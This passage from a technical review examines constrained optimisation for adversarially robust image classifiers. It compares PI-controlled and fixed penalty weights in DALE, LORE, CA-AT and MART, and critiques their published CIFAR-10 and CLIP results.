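ν ← max( ν + η_ν · v, (1 − η_ν/(2b)) · ν )

The second expression inside the last maximum only limits how fast ν can fall. The network now responds to a violation immediately, before ν grows. In the spring equation, the penalty adds 2b · (v′)² to the friction at the solution. For the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the friction becomes −1.15 + 1.5b, which is positive when b is above about 0.77.

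Proportional-integral (PI) control leaves the Lagrangian alone and changes the multiplier update instead:

ν ← max( 0, ν + η_ν · v_t + ω · (v_t − v_{t−1}) )

The new term responds to the change in the violation since the last update. Over many updates these changes add up to a term proportional to the current violation, which explains the name. The table applies both updates to the invented clean losses used earlier for DALE, with a limit of 0.8 and a dual step size of 0.5:

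| Clean loss | Change in violation | ν, basic update | ν, PI update with ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.40 | −0.90 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | −0.40 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.975 | 0.20 |

When the clean loss is 1.40, still far above the limit, the PI update already lowers ν because the loss is falling fast. In the last row, the update raises ν even though the network meets the limit, because the loss is rising again. In a real run the losses would also differ, since they depend on ν.

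Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, show that the usual remedies for slow training can make learned weights less stable. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, corresponds to a negative ω, so it raises ν faster when the violation is already shrinking. In a small test with a linear classifier, gradient ascent, momentum and Adam failed to find the correct multipliers at any step size tested. PI control found them when ω was at least 1, and a larger ω widened the range of dual step sizes that worked. Every run that did not diverge still classified all the data correctly, so a model can classify well even if its multipliers have not settled.

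Overshoot lowered accuracy in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with each layer allowed to keep at most 30% of its weights. With basic updates, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With PI updates, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above, and accuracy was 86.2%. Resetting ν to zero whenever a layer met its limit gave 85.3%, with violations of up to 1.2 points. Resets are risky when the measurements are noisy, because one lucky batch can make a constraint look satisfied.

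### Two forms of one method

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that for equality constraints, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method produce the same parameters at every step if ω = 2b and the starting multipliers match. Under the augmented Lagrangian, the weight that acts on the network is ν + 2b · v. At each step, ν changes by η_ν · v, and 2b · v changes by 2b times the change in v. The sum of these changes is the PI update. The result also holds if Adam or another gradient-based optimiser updates the parameters.

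When the constraint is an inequality, such as a limit on clean loss, the two methods can take different paths because they cut off negative values at different points, but they can still settle at the same solutions. For every local solution that meets some standard regularity conditions, there is a threshold for ω above which training converges if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. The error then shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. If ω is large enough, training also approaches the solution without oscillating. In the cosine problem, the threshold for convergence, calculated from the spring equation, is about 1.5 for ε = 0.5 and 4.6 for ε = 0.8. Ramirez and colleagues used ω = 12, well above both.

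This guarantee is only local, so training may never reach the neighbourhood of a solution, and the solution it does reach may be poor. Calculating the threshold requires knowing the solution, and a very large ω slows training by making the problem badly conditioned. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest increasing ω whenever the violation fails to shrink, as users of the augmented Lagrangian often do with b, but they tried this only on a problem with one parameter.

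Their proof also assumes exact measurements, functions with second derivatives, and one parameter step for each multiplier update. ReLU networks do not have second derivatives everywhere. If training takes several parameter steps between multiplier updates, the equivalence holds only for the first step. PI control then minimises the ordinary Lagrangian with ν frozen, so Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian instead. Their advice applies to DALE, in which Robey and colleagues compute the violation from the clean loss over the whole training set, which would take far too long to do after every batch.

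### Tuning a step size instead of a weight

The learned multiplier replaces one setting, the penalty weight, with another, the dual step size. Ramirez and colleagues compared how hard the two are to tune. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as dual step sizes. Five of them show the pattern:

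| Value | As a fixed weight: average probability / accuracy (%) | As a dual step size: average probability / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0 / 99.8 | 59.6 / 96.3 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 / 99.8 | 70.0 / 84.3 |
| 1 | 54.2 / 99.5 | 70.0 / 84.3 |
| 2.15 | 75.0 / 74.0 | 70.0 / 84.3 |
| 100 | 99.5 / 50.0 | 70.0 / 84.3 |

None of the 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 dual step sizes did. The five that missed were the smallest, including zero, at which ν never changes. In the successful runs, ν ended at about 1.83, between the tested weights of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep may well find a fixed weight in that gap that meets the target. This might take only a few more runs, but someone using a multiplier would not need them.

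The multiplier is also easy to learn in this problem, because the model has three parameters, training uses all the data at every step, and the basic update converges without damping. In the cosine problem, no dual step size makes the basic update converge to the solution. PI control does converge to it, but adds a second setting, ω. Ramirez and colleagues concede that having to tune such settings for each new problem discourages people from using these methods.

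They also used bisection to find a penalty weight for a small MNIST network that could keep at most half of its weights. Getting within one percentage point of that limit took seven runs, two for the ends of the range and five in between. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven, including the one that kept only 25% of the weights, although they describe overshooting as harmful to performance. For this network, the search improved control over the model's size but made almost no difference to training accuracy.

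Learning the multiplier adds little to the time for a single run. On the probability task, Ramirez and colleagues measured a median of 5.68 seconds with a learned multiplier and 5.40 without one, a 5.2% increase. For a network with a limit on its weights, the median rose 1.6%, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

None of these tuning and timing experiments involves robustness. In adversarial training the relative overhead should also be small, because the attack takes up most of the computation. With ten attack steps, each image needs at least eleven forward and backward passes per epoch, so one extra forward pass to measure the clean loss would add roughly 3% to the computation.

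### What robust training adds

Researchers have studied damped multipliers under noisy measurements, but on a fairness task. None of the damping studies discussed here tests an attack that changes with the network. Research on learning-rate drops and on choosing a final checkpoint has mostly used fixed penalty weights.

Noise is a particular problem for PI control because the controller reacts to differences between measurements. Suppose the clean loss of single images has a standard deviation of 1. The average over a batch of 128 then has a standard error of about 0.09, and the difference between two successive batches has a standard deviation of about 0.125. At ω = 12, this noise alone would move ν by about 1.5 at every step.

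Sohrabi and colleagues saw noisy, unstable multipliers when they trained a classifier on census data with ten fairness constraints, even though they updated the multipliers only once per epoch from the whole training set. To steady them, they apply ω to changes in a running average of the violation, which keeps 99% of its old value at each update. In the example with batches of 128, this would reduce the random movement of ν from 1.5 to about 0.01. On the fairness task, it reduced the violations faster than basic updates did and raised training accuracy from 89% to 92.4%, although the largest violation ended at about 1.7% either way. But such an average reflects roughly the last 100 updates, which would be half of DALE's 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with one update per epoch.

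The attack affects the multiplier most directly when the limit applies to the loss under attack, as in the experiments of Chamon and colleagues. A weak attack then makes the violation look smaller than it is, so ν ends up too low. A limit on clean loss avoids this error because measuring the violation requires no attack. But the network still trains on perturbations that change as it learns, so the curvature that acts as friction can change abruptly.

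A drop in the learning rate can also bring oscillations back. If the spring equation includes the learning rate η_θ, the parameter oscillates around the solution whenever

η_θ · A² < 4 · η_ν · (v′)²

where A includes any added damping. Cutting η_θ tenfold while leaving η_ν unchanged can therefore turn a smooth approach into an oscillating one. Cutting both by the same factor would avoid this. Robey and colleagues describe a single rise and fall of ν in the run they plot, so basic updates with a small dual step size may be stable enough for DALE, at least before the first cut.

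The period after that cut matters most because of robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The network's test error under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves, but their best checkpoints had higher error. A multiplier disturbed by the cut would have only a few epochs to settle before the best checkpoint.

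Checkpoint choice can matter more than the choice of training method. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, matched the published TRADES result (43.2% error versus 43.4%). In their own TRADES run, error rose from 44.1% at the best epoch to 50.6% at the end.

With a learned multiplier, the saved networks also differ in how well they meet the limit on clean loss. The common practice of choosing the network with the highest PGD accuracy may favour one that exceeds the limit, because a higher clean loss leaves more room for robustness. As in a grid search, it is safer to first discard networks that exceed the limit on held-out images. Rice and colleagues did not use learned multipliers. Liu and colleagues compared the best and last epochs with a learned weight, but that weight, γ, applied to perturbations rather than clean loss.

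## Experiments comparing fixed and learned weights

A learned weight can update stably and still be no better than a fixed one. The two most direct comparisons in adversarial training are the CIFAR-10 tests of DALE and the tests of LORE, a method for fine-tuning image encoders. Both papers report a gain from learning the weight, but other differences between the runs could explain much of each gain.

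### What a fair comparison needs

A learned weight can help by producing a network that no fixed weight produces, or by finding an equally good network in fewer runs. To show that the networks are better, researchers have to search both kinds of weight thoroughly. Showing that a learned weight reduces the number of runs requires counting all of them, including those used to tune the multiplier's settings. For DALE, for example, Robey and colleagues list seven dual step sizes and six noise levels, in addition to the limits on clean loss.

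Comparisons should consider clean and robust accuracy together, either by comparing the robust accuracy of networks with matched clean accuracy or by comparing the two methods' full Pareto fronts.

The grid of fixed weights should extend until results get worse on both sides of the best value. Each setting needs several runs with different seeds, because the differences are often a point or less.

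Comparisons should use the same number of attack steps to train every network and the same strong attack to test it, because changing the attack can have almost the same effect as changing the limit. DALE reached 84.0% clean accuracy and 50.2% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 1.0 and three attack steps, and 83.8% and 50.1% with a limit of 0.8 and ten steps.

Two more runs would help identify the cause of a gain. One would fix the weight at the multiplier's final value, and the other would replay the multiplier's path as a preset schedule. If the fixed weight did as well as the learned one, the multiplier would have been useful only for finding that value. If only the replay did as well, changing the weight during training would help, but feedback from the limit would be unnecessary.

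### DALE against ten fixed weights

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD. For the comparison, they ran DALE without the multiplier update, so that the weight ν on the clean loss stayed constant:

| Fixed ν | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| 0.3 | 86.3 | 48.2 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 47.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
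| 0.6 | 85.7 | 46.4 |
| 0.7 | 85.8 | 46.0 |
| 0.8 | 84.9 | 45.9 |
| 0.9 | 85.0 | 45.7 |
| 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

Their main results include three runs with a learned multiplier. These reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 48.4% under PGD at ρ = 0.5, 85.0% and 50.1% at ρ = 0.8, and 82.1% and 51.7% at ρ = 1.0. A fuller list in the appendix differs slightly. It gives the last result for a limit of 1.1, as does the paper's discussion, and it has a lower clean accuracy at 0.8:

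| Limit ρ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 92.4 | 11.9 |
| 0.3 | 88.7 | 31.2 |
| 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| 0.6 | 85.6 | 49.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 |
| 0.8 | 83.8 | 50.1 |
| 0.9 | 83.8 | 51.3 |
| 1.0 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 |

Robey and colleagues conclude that DALE's strong robustness relies on updating the multiplier during training. Their results contradict this for part of the range. A fixed weight of 0.1 gives higher clean accuracy and robustness than the learned runs at limits of 0.5 and 0.6. It matches the clean accuracy of the learned run at 0.4 and is 5.2 points more robust. A fixed weight of 0.2 beats all three learned runs on both measures.

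The next table gives the highest accuracy under PGD that each method reached while keeping clean accuracy above a minimum:

| Minimum clean accuracy (%) | Best fixed weight: PGD (%) | Best learned weight: PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | none | 31.2 |
| 86 | 49.5 | 48.4 |
| 85 | 49.5 | 50.3 |
| 83 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| 82 | 49.5 | 51.7 |

A fixed weight gives higher robust accuracy when clean accuracy must be at least 86%, and learned weights do when the minimum is 85% or lower. But robust accuracy with fixed weights stays at 49.5% because the best weight for robustness, 0.1, is also the smallest one tried. No fixed-weight network has a clean accuracy below 84.5%, so none is comparable with the learned run at 82.1%. Weights of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 would probably have produced comparable networks. Without them, it is unclear whether the learned run's robust accuracy of 51.7% comes from learning the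 weight or from putting less weight on clean loss.

The closest comparison is between the learned run at a limit of 0.7 and the fixed weight 0.1. The learned run is 0.8 points more robust and 1.1 points less accurate on clean images. If only one of the two networks is right on 10% to 20% of the 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference in robustness is roughly 0.3 to 0.45 points, so 0.8 points is about two standard errors. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty, and Robey and colleagues report only one result for each setting. The two results for a limit of 0.8 differ by 1.2 points in clean accuracy, so this variation could be substantial if both come from real runs at that limit.

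The ResNet-50 results are more erratic. Loosening the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 raised accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 52.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Every limit looser than 0.6 gave a network that was worse on both measures. If training were exact, loosening the limit could never raise the robust loss, so some of these runs probably ended far from the best network for their limit. Repeated runs would show whether chance was responsible. Robey and colleagues did not train a ResNet-50 with fixed weights or report such a test on MNIST, where the best accuracy under PGD was 94.5% for DALE and 94.0% for TRADES.

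The published tables also list only accuracies, not how closely each network met its limit on clean loss. A multiplier is meant to control how closely the limit is met, which could justify using one even if a fixed weight gave the same accuracy.

### The lead over TRADES

DALE's most striking result is its lead over TRADES, and most of that lead remains when the penalty weight is fixed. The run with a learned weight listed at a limit of 0.8 has 85.0% clean accuracy, against 80.7% for TRADES, and is 0.5 points more robust. The run with a fixed weight of 0.1 has clean accuracy 5.7 points higher than TRADES and is 0.1 points less robust.

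On CIFAR-10, DALE with a fixed weight minimises almost the same objective as TRADES, so the gap between their results is puzzling. Robey and colleagues ran TRADES at β = 6, which corresponds to ν = 1/6, between the fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 tested for DALE. The DALE networks trained with those two weights have about six points more clean accuracy than the TRADES network at nearly equal robustness. The small amount of noise in DALE's attack seems unlikely to explain the gap.

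The scale of the loss may explain some of the difference. At ν = 1/6, DALE's loss is one sixth of the TRADES loss. In gradient descent, dividing the loss by six has the same effect as using one sixth of the learning rate and six times the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. If both methods used the same nominal learning rate and weight decay, they trained under quite different conditions. DALE's longer schedule is a less likely cause, since Robey and colleagues saw almost no difference when they ran the baselines for 120 epochs instead of 200.

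In the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by about five points as β rose from 1 to 5. The corresponding change in DALE's fixed weight is from 1.0 to 0.2, but there clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.8%. Putting less weight on clean loss should not improve clean accuracy by itself, so something else must have changed along with the weight. Eight of the ten fixed-weight networks are worse than another network in the series on both measures, which also suggests that the series mostly does not show a trade-off between the two.

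Learning the weight ν also changes the scale of the loss, since the total gradient shrinks as ν falls. Part of any gain from learning could therefore come from a changing effective learning rate. Dividing the loss by 1 + ν, so that its two coefficients add up to one, would reduce this effect. Retuning the learning rate for each fixed weight would be a more thorough check but would take more compute.

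### Reruns and stronger attacks

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the tables from the DALE paper and its conclusion about updating the multiplier. The paper says that DALE outperforms the state of the art on standard benchmarks, but the thesis is more cautious overall, saying that DALE performs similarly and sometimes better.

Another chapter includes DALE as a baseline for a different method and reports its accuracy under PGD at radius 8/255:

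| Training | CIFAR-10: clean / PGD (%) | SVHN: clean / PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.38 / 47.07 | 91.19 / 44.89 |
| TRADES | 80.42 / 48.54 | 86.16 / 54.89 |
| MART | 81.54 / 48.90 | 90.20 / 45.23 |
| DALE | 84.83 / 50.02 | 93.85 / 51.98 |

The CIFAR-10 result is close to the one in the original paper. On SVHN, DALE's clean accuracy is 7.7 points higher than that of TRADES, but its accuracy under attack is 2.9 points lower. The table does not include a fixed-weight version of DALE, so it does not show whether learning the weight caused the gain.

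The three chapters on adversarial perturbations report no AutoAttack result for DALE, which matters because a stronger attack can change the ranking of methods. In another experiment in those chapters, Robey tested several networks with 40-step PGD and with APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD with an adaptive step size. At their best checkpoints, a TRADES network was 1.9 points more accurate than a PGD-trained one under PGD but 1.0 points less accurate under APGD. Switching to APGD lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by 4.4 points and the PGD-trained network's by 1.6.

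DALE has nearly the same training loss as TRADES, so its accuracy under PGD may be similarly inflated. In the thesis, DALE leads PGD training by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. If switching to APGD lowered the two accuracies by the same amounts as in the other experiment, this lead would almost disappear.

This problem affects the comparison between fixed and learned weights in DALE less, because both versions use the same loss. It could still affect the two versions differently. Li and colleagues found that gradient masking on CIFAR-100 was most common in TRADES at low values of β, which correspond to high values of ν. The fixed weight 0.1 corresponds to β = 10, well above those values, while a multiplier learned under a strict limit might be near them for much of training. AutoAttack results for just three networks, trained with the fixed weight 0.1 and the learned weights at limits of 0.7 and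 1.1, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### One multiplier for each image

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate weight for every image. It mainly fine-tunes the image encoder of CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies an image without further training by picking the sentence, such as "This is a photo of a dog", whose embedding is closest to the image's.

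Write g(x) for the embedding that the encoder gives during fine-tuning and g₀(x) for the one from the original, frozen encoder. An earlier method, FARE, minimises the average of

max ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖², with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This keeps the embedding of a perturbed image close to the original embedding of the clean one, and needs no class labels. FARE has no separate clean term. LORE adds a limit that should hold for almost every image:

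‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖g₀(x)‖²

At ρ = 0.1, a clean embedding may move by up to √0.1, or about 32%, of its original length. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that its cosine similarity to any text embedding then changes by at most 2√ρ, or about 0.63. This guarantee is weak, because cosine similarity only runs from −1 to 1.

DALE's single multiplier responds only to the average clean loss. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and two images have relative squared distances of 0.02 and 0.18. Their average is 0.10, so a single multiplier would not change, even though the second image is far over the limit. Separate multipliers would fall for the first image and rise for the second.

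Fine-tuning lasts one to five passes through the data, which is too few to adjust millions of separate multipliers. Khodabandeh and colleagues therefore train a small two-layer network to output the multiplier from the original embedding, so images with similar embeddings get similar multipliers. For each batch, a ten-step PGD attack produces the perturbed images, then the encoder takes five gradient steps and the multiplier network takes one. Their plots show most of the clean embeddings moving within the limit as training continues.

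### LORE's results

The most relevant experiment compares LORE with FARE plus a fixed penalty, λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖². Khodabandeh and colleagues trained both on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at radius 2/255. They varied ρ across ten LORE models and λ for the penalty. In their plot, LORE's front lies above the penalty's, with higher robust accuracy at similar or better clean accuracy. Comparing whole fronts is the right design, but they report the result only as a plot, with no table of accuracies and no spread across seeds, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

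The tables compare LORE with plain FARE. The attacks are AutoAttack's two versions of APGD, run for 100 steps each. The next table gives average accuracy over 13 zero-shot data sets for encoders trained on ImageNet. The original CLIP averages 64.0% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

| Training radius | Clean: FARE / LORE (%) | Attack at 2/255: FARE / LORE (%) | Attack at 4/255: FARE / LORE (%) |
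|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0 / 60.5 | 17.0 / 20.8 | 1.8 / 3.0 |
| 2/255 | 54.1 / 57.0 | 26.7 / 29.6 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
| 4/255 | 44.7 / 50.2 | 30.1 / 35.0 | 18.2 / 22.5 |
| 8/255 | 31.0 / 41.2 | 23.8 / 31.9 | 18.0 / 24.2 |

LORE has higher clean and robust accuracy than FARE in every row. FARE does not match LORE even when trained at a different radius. Under the attack at 2/255, the LORE encoder trained at 4/255 has nearly five points more robust accuracy and 5.5 points more clean accuracy than the best FARE encoder.

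LORE's lead does not hold in every test. For the smaller of two DINOv2 encoders, which learn from images without text, LORE raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3% at a training radius of 4/255, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 fell slightly, from 51.2% to 50.0%.

FARE has no clean term, which is equivalent to a fixed weight of zero. These tables therefore show that preserving clean embeddings is useful, but they cannot show that learning the weight helps. A well-chosen fixed penalty might provide much of the same benefit, and only the plotted front tests this.

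LORE may also have trained the encoder more. Khodabandeh and colleagues gave FARE the same learning rate and number of epochs, but LORE takes five encoder steps per batch. If FARE takes one, as is usual, LORE made five times as many updates. In their tests, increasing the number of steps from one to three or five improved both clean and robust accuracy. For a fair comparison, the penalty runs would also need five steps per batch, but Khodabandeh and colleagues do not specify this in their listed training settings.

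Training times allow a partial comparison of the compute FARE and LORE need, and neither method was consistently faster. To reach 30% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 on ImageNet-100, a ViT-B/16 encoder needed 64 minutes with FARE and 23 with LORE. A ConvNeXt-B encoder needed 34 minutes with FARE and 60 with LORE. These times do not account for clean accuracy.

Khodabandeh and colleagues also chose different values of the limit ρ for different tasks. For the ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet, they used 0.1 at training radii up to 4/255 and 0.2 at larger ones. For the same encoder on CIFAR-10 they used 0.01, and for the smaller DINOv2 encoder they used 0.05.

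Results under Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, show no sign of gradient masking. At 4/255 it left the LORE encoder trained at that radius with 33.5% accuracy and the matching FARE encoder with 30.0%, far above their accuracies under APGD. The table labels these figures as averages over the 13 zero-shot data sets, but its clean accuracies are those for ImageNet. A more serious anomaly appears in another table, where the accuracy under attack of a ConvNeXt-B encoder trained with LORE at 8/255 rises from 38.3% at 4/255 to 47.2% at 8/255. The FARE figures also rise. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so either the attack failed at 8/255 or the figures are wrong.

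### How much comes from weighting images separately

Khodabandeh and colleagues also trained a version of LORE with one learned multiplier for all images instead of a separate one for each. Its clean accuracy was similar to that of the full method, but its robust accuracy was consistently lower during training. With clean accuracy roughly equal, this is good evidence that separate multipliers helped, at least in the one setting they plot. They report the difference only as a pair of curves. The multiplier network added little computation, since 50 iterations took 551 seconds with it and 533 with a single multiplier.

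LORE's entire gain over the fixed penalty may therefore come from weighting images separately. Once a single multiplier has settled, it defines the same objective as a fixed penalty with the same weight. If the single-multiplier version lies on the penalty's front, learning one weight only provides a way to find that weight. If it lies between the penalty's front and LORE's, learning the weight and weighting images separately both help. Khodabandeh and colleagues plot the penalty and the single multiplier separately, so their results do not show which is the case.

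The gain from separate multipliers is surprising in theory, because any encoder that meets the limit on every image also meets it on average. Separate limits therefore leave fewer encoders to choose from, and with perfect training they could not give a lower robust loss than the average limit. The higher robust accuracy must come from better optimisation, better performance on new images or a difference between the embedding loss and accuracy. Khodabandeh and colleagues favour the first explanation, suggesting that the limits help training avoid poor local minima.

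The early steps of training support that explanation. Under FARE, clean accuracy drops sharply at the start, especially at large radii. Under LORE, the average multiplier is high at this stage and the drop is much smaller. But a penalty that starts high and decreases on a fixed schedule might also limit the drop, and the comparison with constant values of λ does not test this.

Their bound on the duality gap does not explain the gain either. The proof follows that of Robey and colleagues and, like theirs, omits a term proportional to the multiplier. In this case, the term is missing because the proof wrongly sets the stricter problem's multipliers to zero. Even without that term, the bound grows with the size of the perturbation and does not vanish for richer networks.

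A more informative experiment would freeze the trained multiplier network and use its weights to fine-tune a new encoder from the start, so that each image has its own fixed weight. If the new encoder matched LORE, the benefit would come from the weights differing between images. If it did worse, changing the weights during training would matter as well.

### Independent tests and other uses

Later work on robust CLIP encoders has not yet tested LORE independently. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) evaluates encoders with AutoAttack, which would be a stronger test than the two attacks used for LORE's main tables, but its five baselines include FARE and not LORE. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), which fine-tunes on Tiny ImageNet, also compares its method with FARE but not LORE. It reports that one version of its method exceeds FARE's average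 zero-shot robustness by 17.46%, although FARE had the highest clean accuracy. FARE is thus fairly easy to beat on robustness alone, and a lead over it is little evidence of how LORE compares with newer methods.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies learned weights to agents that learn by trial and error. Researchers usually make such agents robust by adding a penalty with a fixed weight, which they choose by trying several values. The paper instead requires the agent's worst-case return (its total reward under attack) to stay above a chosen level d. The weight λ rises when the return is below d and falls as robustness improves. A second constraint limits how much the agent's behaviour may change in one update.

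Here λ multiplies the robust term, whereas in DALE and LORE the multiplier applies to clean performance. An agent's designer may well know what return is acceptable under attack, so d can be a natural requirement. But as with any limit on performance under attack, training with a weak attack would leave the weight too low, and testing with the same attack would hide the problem.

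## Adaptive weights without a stated constraint

Some methods adjust a weight during training without a target for clean or robust loss. The weight may depend, for example, on the angle between two gradients or on how easily an attack succeeds on each image. Unlike a preset schedule such as the one for κ, these rules respond to the state of the network, but they include no limit ρ that it must satisfy.

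The guarantees for multipliers therefore do not apply. DALE's updates bound the average clean loss because ν adds up past violations of the limit, and the duality theorems compare the result with the best network that meets the limit. An adaptive rule may still work well. If its weight settles and training finds an exact minimum at that weight, Everett's theorem applies as it would to a fixed weight, although nobody has specified which trade-off the rule should reach.

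### Weights from the angle between gradients

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, set the weight from two gradients with respect to the network's parameters: g_c for the clean loss and g_a for the loss on PGD examples. The cosine φ of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their measure of conflict is

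μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − φ)

The conflict measure μ is small if the gradients agree or if either one is close to zero. Xue and colleagues prove that, for small perturbations, μ is at most a constant times the squared perturbation radius, because μ cannot exceed half the squared distance between the two gradients, and this distance grows roughly in proportion to the radius. In a test on two MNIST digits, conflict increased almost quadratically with the radius, though the upper bound does not show that it must increase.

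Their method, CA-AT, has a target cosine γ. If φ is at most γ, the network follows g_a + w · g_c, with

w = (‖g_a‖ / ‖g_c‖) · [ γ · √(1 − φ²) / √(1 − γ²) − φ ]

This weight brings the cosine between the combined gradient and g_c to γ. For gradients of equal length and γ = 0.8, w is 1.33 at φ = 0, 0.65 at φ = 0.5 and zero at φ = 0.8. If φ exceeds γ, the update uses g_c alone, so it jumps from the purely robust gradient to the purely clean one as φ passes 0.8.

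The target γ specifies an angle, so it does not fix the level of either loss. A small enough step always lowers the clean loss, because the combined gradient stays close in direction to g_c. But at γ = 0.8, the same step raises the robust loss whenever φ is below −0.6.

CA-AT stops wherever the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever their lengths and whatever the value of γ. At φ = −1 its formula gives w = ‖g_a‖/‖g_c‖, so the two terms cancel and the update is zero. This contradicts the argument by Xue and colleagues that CA-AT, unlike an equal weighting, does not get stuck when the gradients are exact opposites. Training with a fixed weight stops only where the weighted gradients cancel at that weight.

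### Whether a weighted average falls short

Xue and colleagues claim that a weighted average of the two losses cannot reach a near-optimal trade-off because their gradients conflict. But conflicting gradients should be expected at a good trade-off. If both losses are smooth and neither gradient is zero, the gradients at any Pareto-optimal network must point in opposite directions, since otherwise a small step could lower both losses.

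The experiment on two MNIST digits also counts against the claim. It uses logistic regression, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Both losses are convex in the parameters, so fixed weights can reach practically every Pareto-optimal trade-off. Accuracy fell as the radius grew, but a larger radius makes the adversary stronger, which would lower accuracy under any training method.

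The main evidence comes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, comparing CA-AT at γ = 0.8 with equal fixed weights on the two losses. AutoPGD is another name for APGD:

| Test at radius 8/255 | Equal fixed weights (%) | CA-AT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| FGSM | 51.9 | 76.5 |
| PGD | 47.0 | 74.4 |
| AutoPGD | 40.0 | 63.0 |

CA-AT's 27-point lead under PGD is extraordinarily large, and an appendix reports that the same network reached only 35.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. At γ = 0.9, accuracy was 70.2% under PGD and 24.7% under AutoAttack. Gaps this large suggest gradient masking. Quadrupling the radius to 32/255 lowered CA-AT's accuracy under PGD by only four points, which is another sign of masking, but could also mean that the attack's steps were too small to use the larger radius.

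The tables give AutoAttack results only for CA-AT, so they do not show whether it beats the fixed weights under that attack. Results from Bui and colleagues suggest that it would not beat a good baseline. Their ResNet-18 trained only on PGD examples had almost the same clean accuracy as CA-AT but was seven points more accurate under AutoAttack. The training settings differed, but sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

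Xue and colleagues ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients, to rule out gradient masking. CA-AT networks kept 73% to 75% accuracy, and networks trained with fixed weights kept 67% to 68%. But a network with no robust training, whose accuracy PGD would reduce to almost zero, kept 70.3% under the same attack. The version of Square Attack they used was evidently too weak to detect masking.

The two methods also take steps of different sizes in this comparison, because Xue and colleagues used the same learning rate for both and CA-AT's combined gradient is usually longer than a weighted average. With equal-length gradients, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, it is 1.67 times as long. Comparing five fixed weights with six values of γ is a reasonable start, but they would also need to tune the learning rate for each and compare the resulting fronts under AutoAttack. The results do not establish that a weighted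 average is inadequate or that CA-AT does better.

### Weights for individual images

Earlier methods gave each image its own weight. LORE does too, but each of its multipliers corresponds to a stated constraint. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, began with a network that misclassified 13% of its training images. When they retrained it without perturbing those images, robustness dropped sharply. Leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference.

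Their method, MART, therefore puts more weight on images that the network gets wrong. Write p(x) for the predicted probabilities on a clean image, p(x′) for those on its perturbed copy, and p_y for the probability of the correct label. The loss for one image is

B(x′) + λ · D( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

B is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the probability of the most likely wrong label, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that TRADES uses. An image with p_y = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1 on the divergence, and one with p_y = 0.2 gets 0.8. The weights change as the network learns, but λ stays fixed and someone still has to choose it.

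MART's advantage over TRADES depends on the attack. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Bui and colleagues, standard MART did better than TRADES under PGD but worse under AutoAttack, where the difference was within sampling noise.

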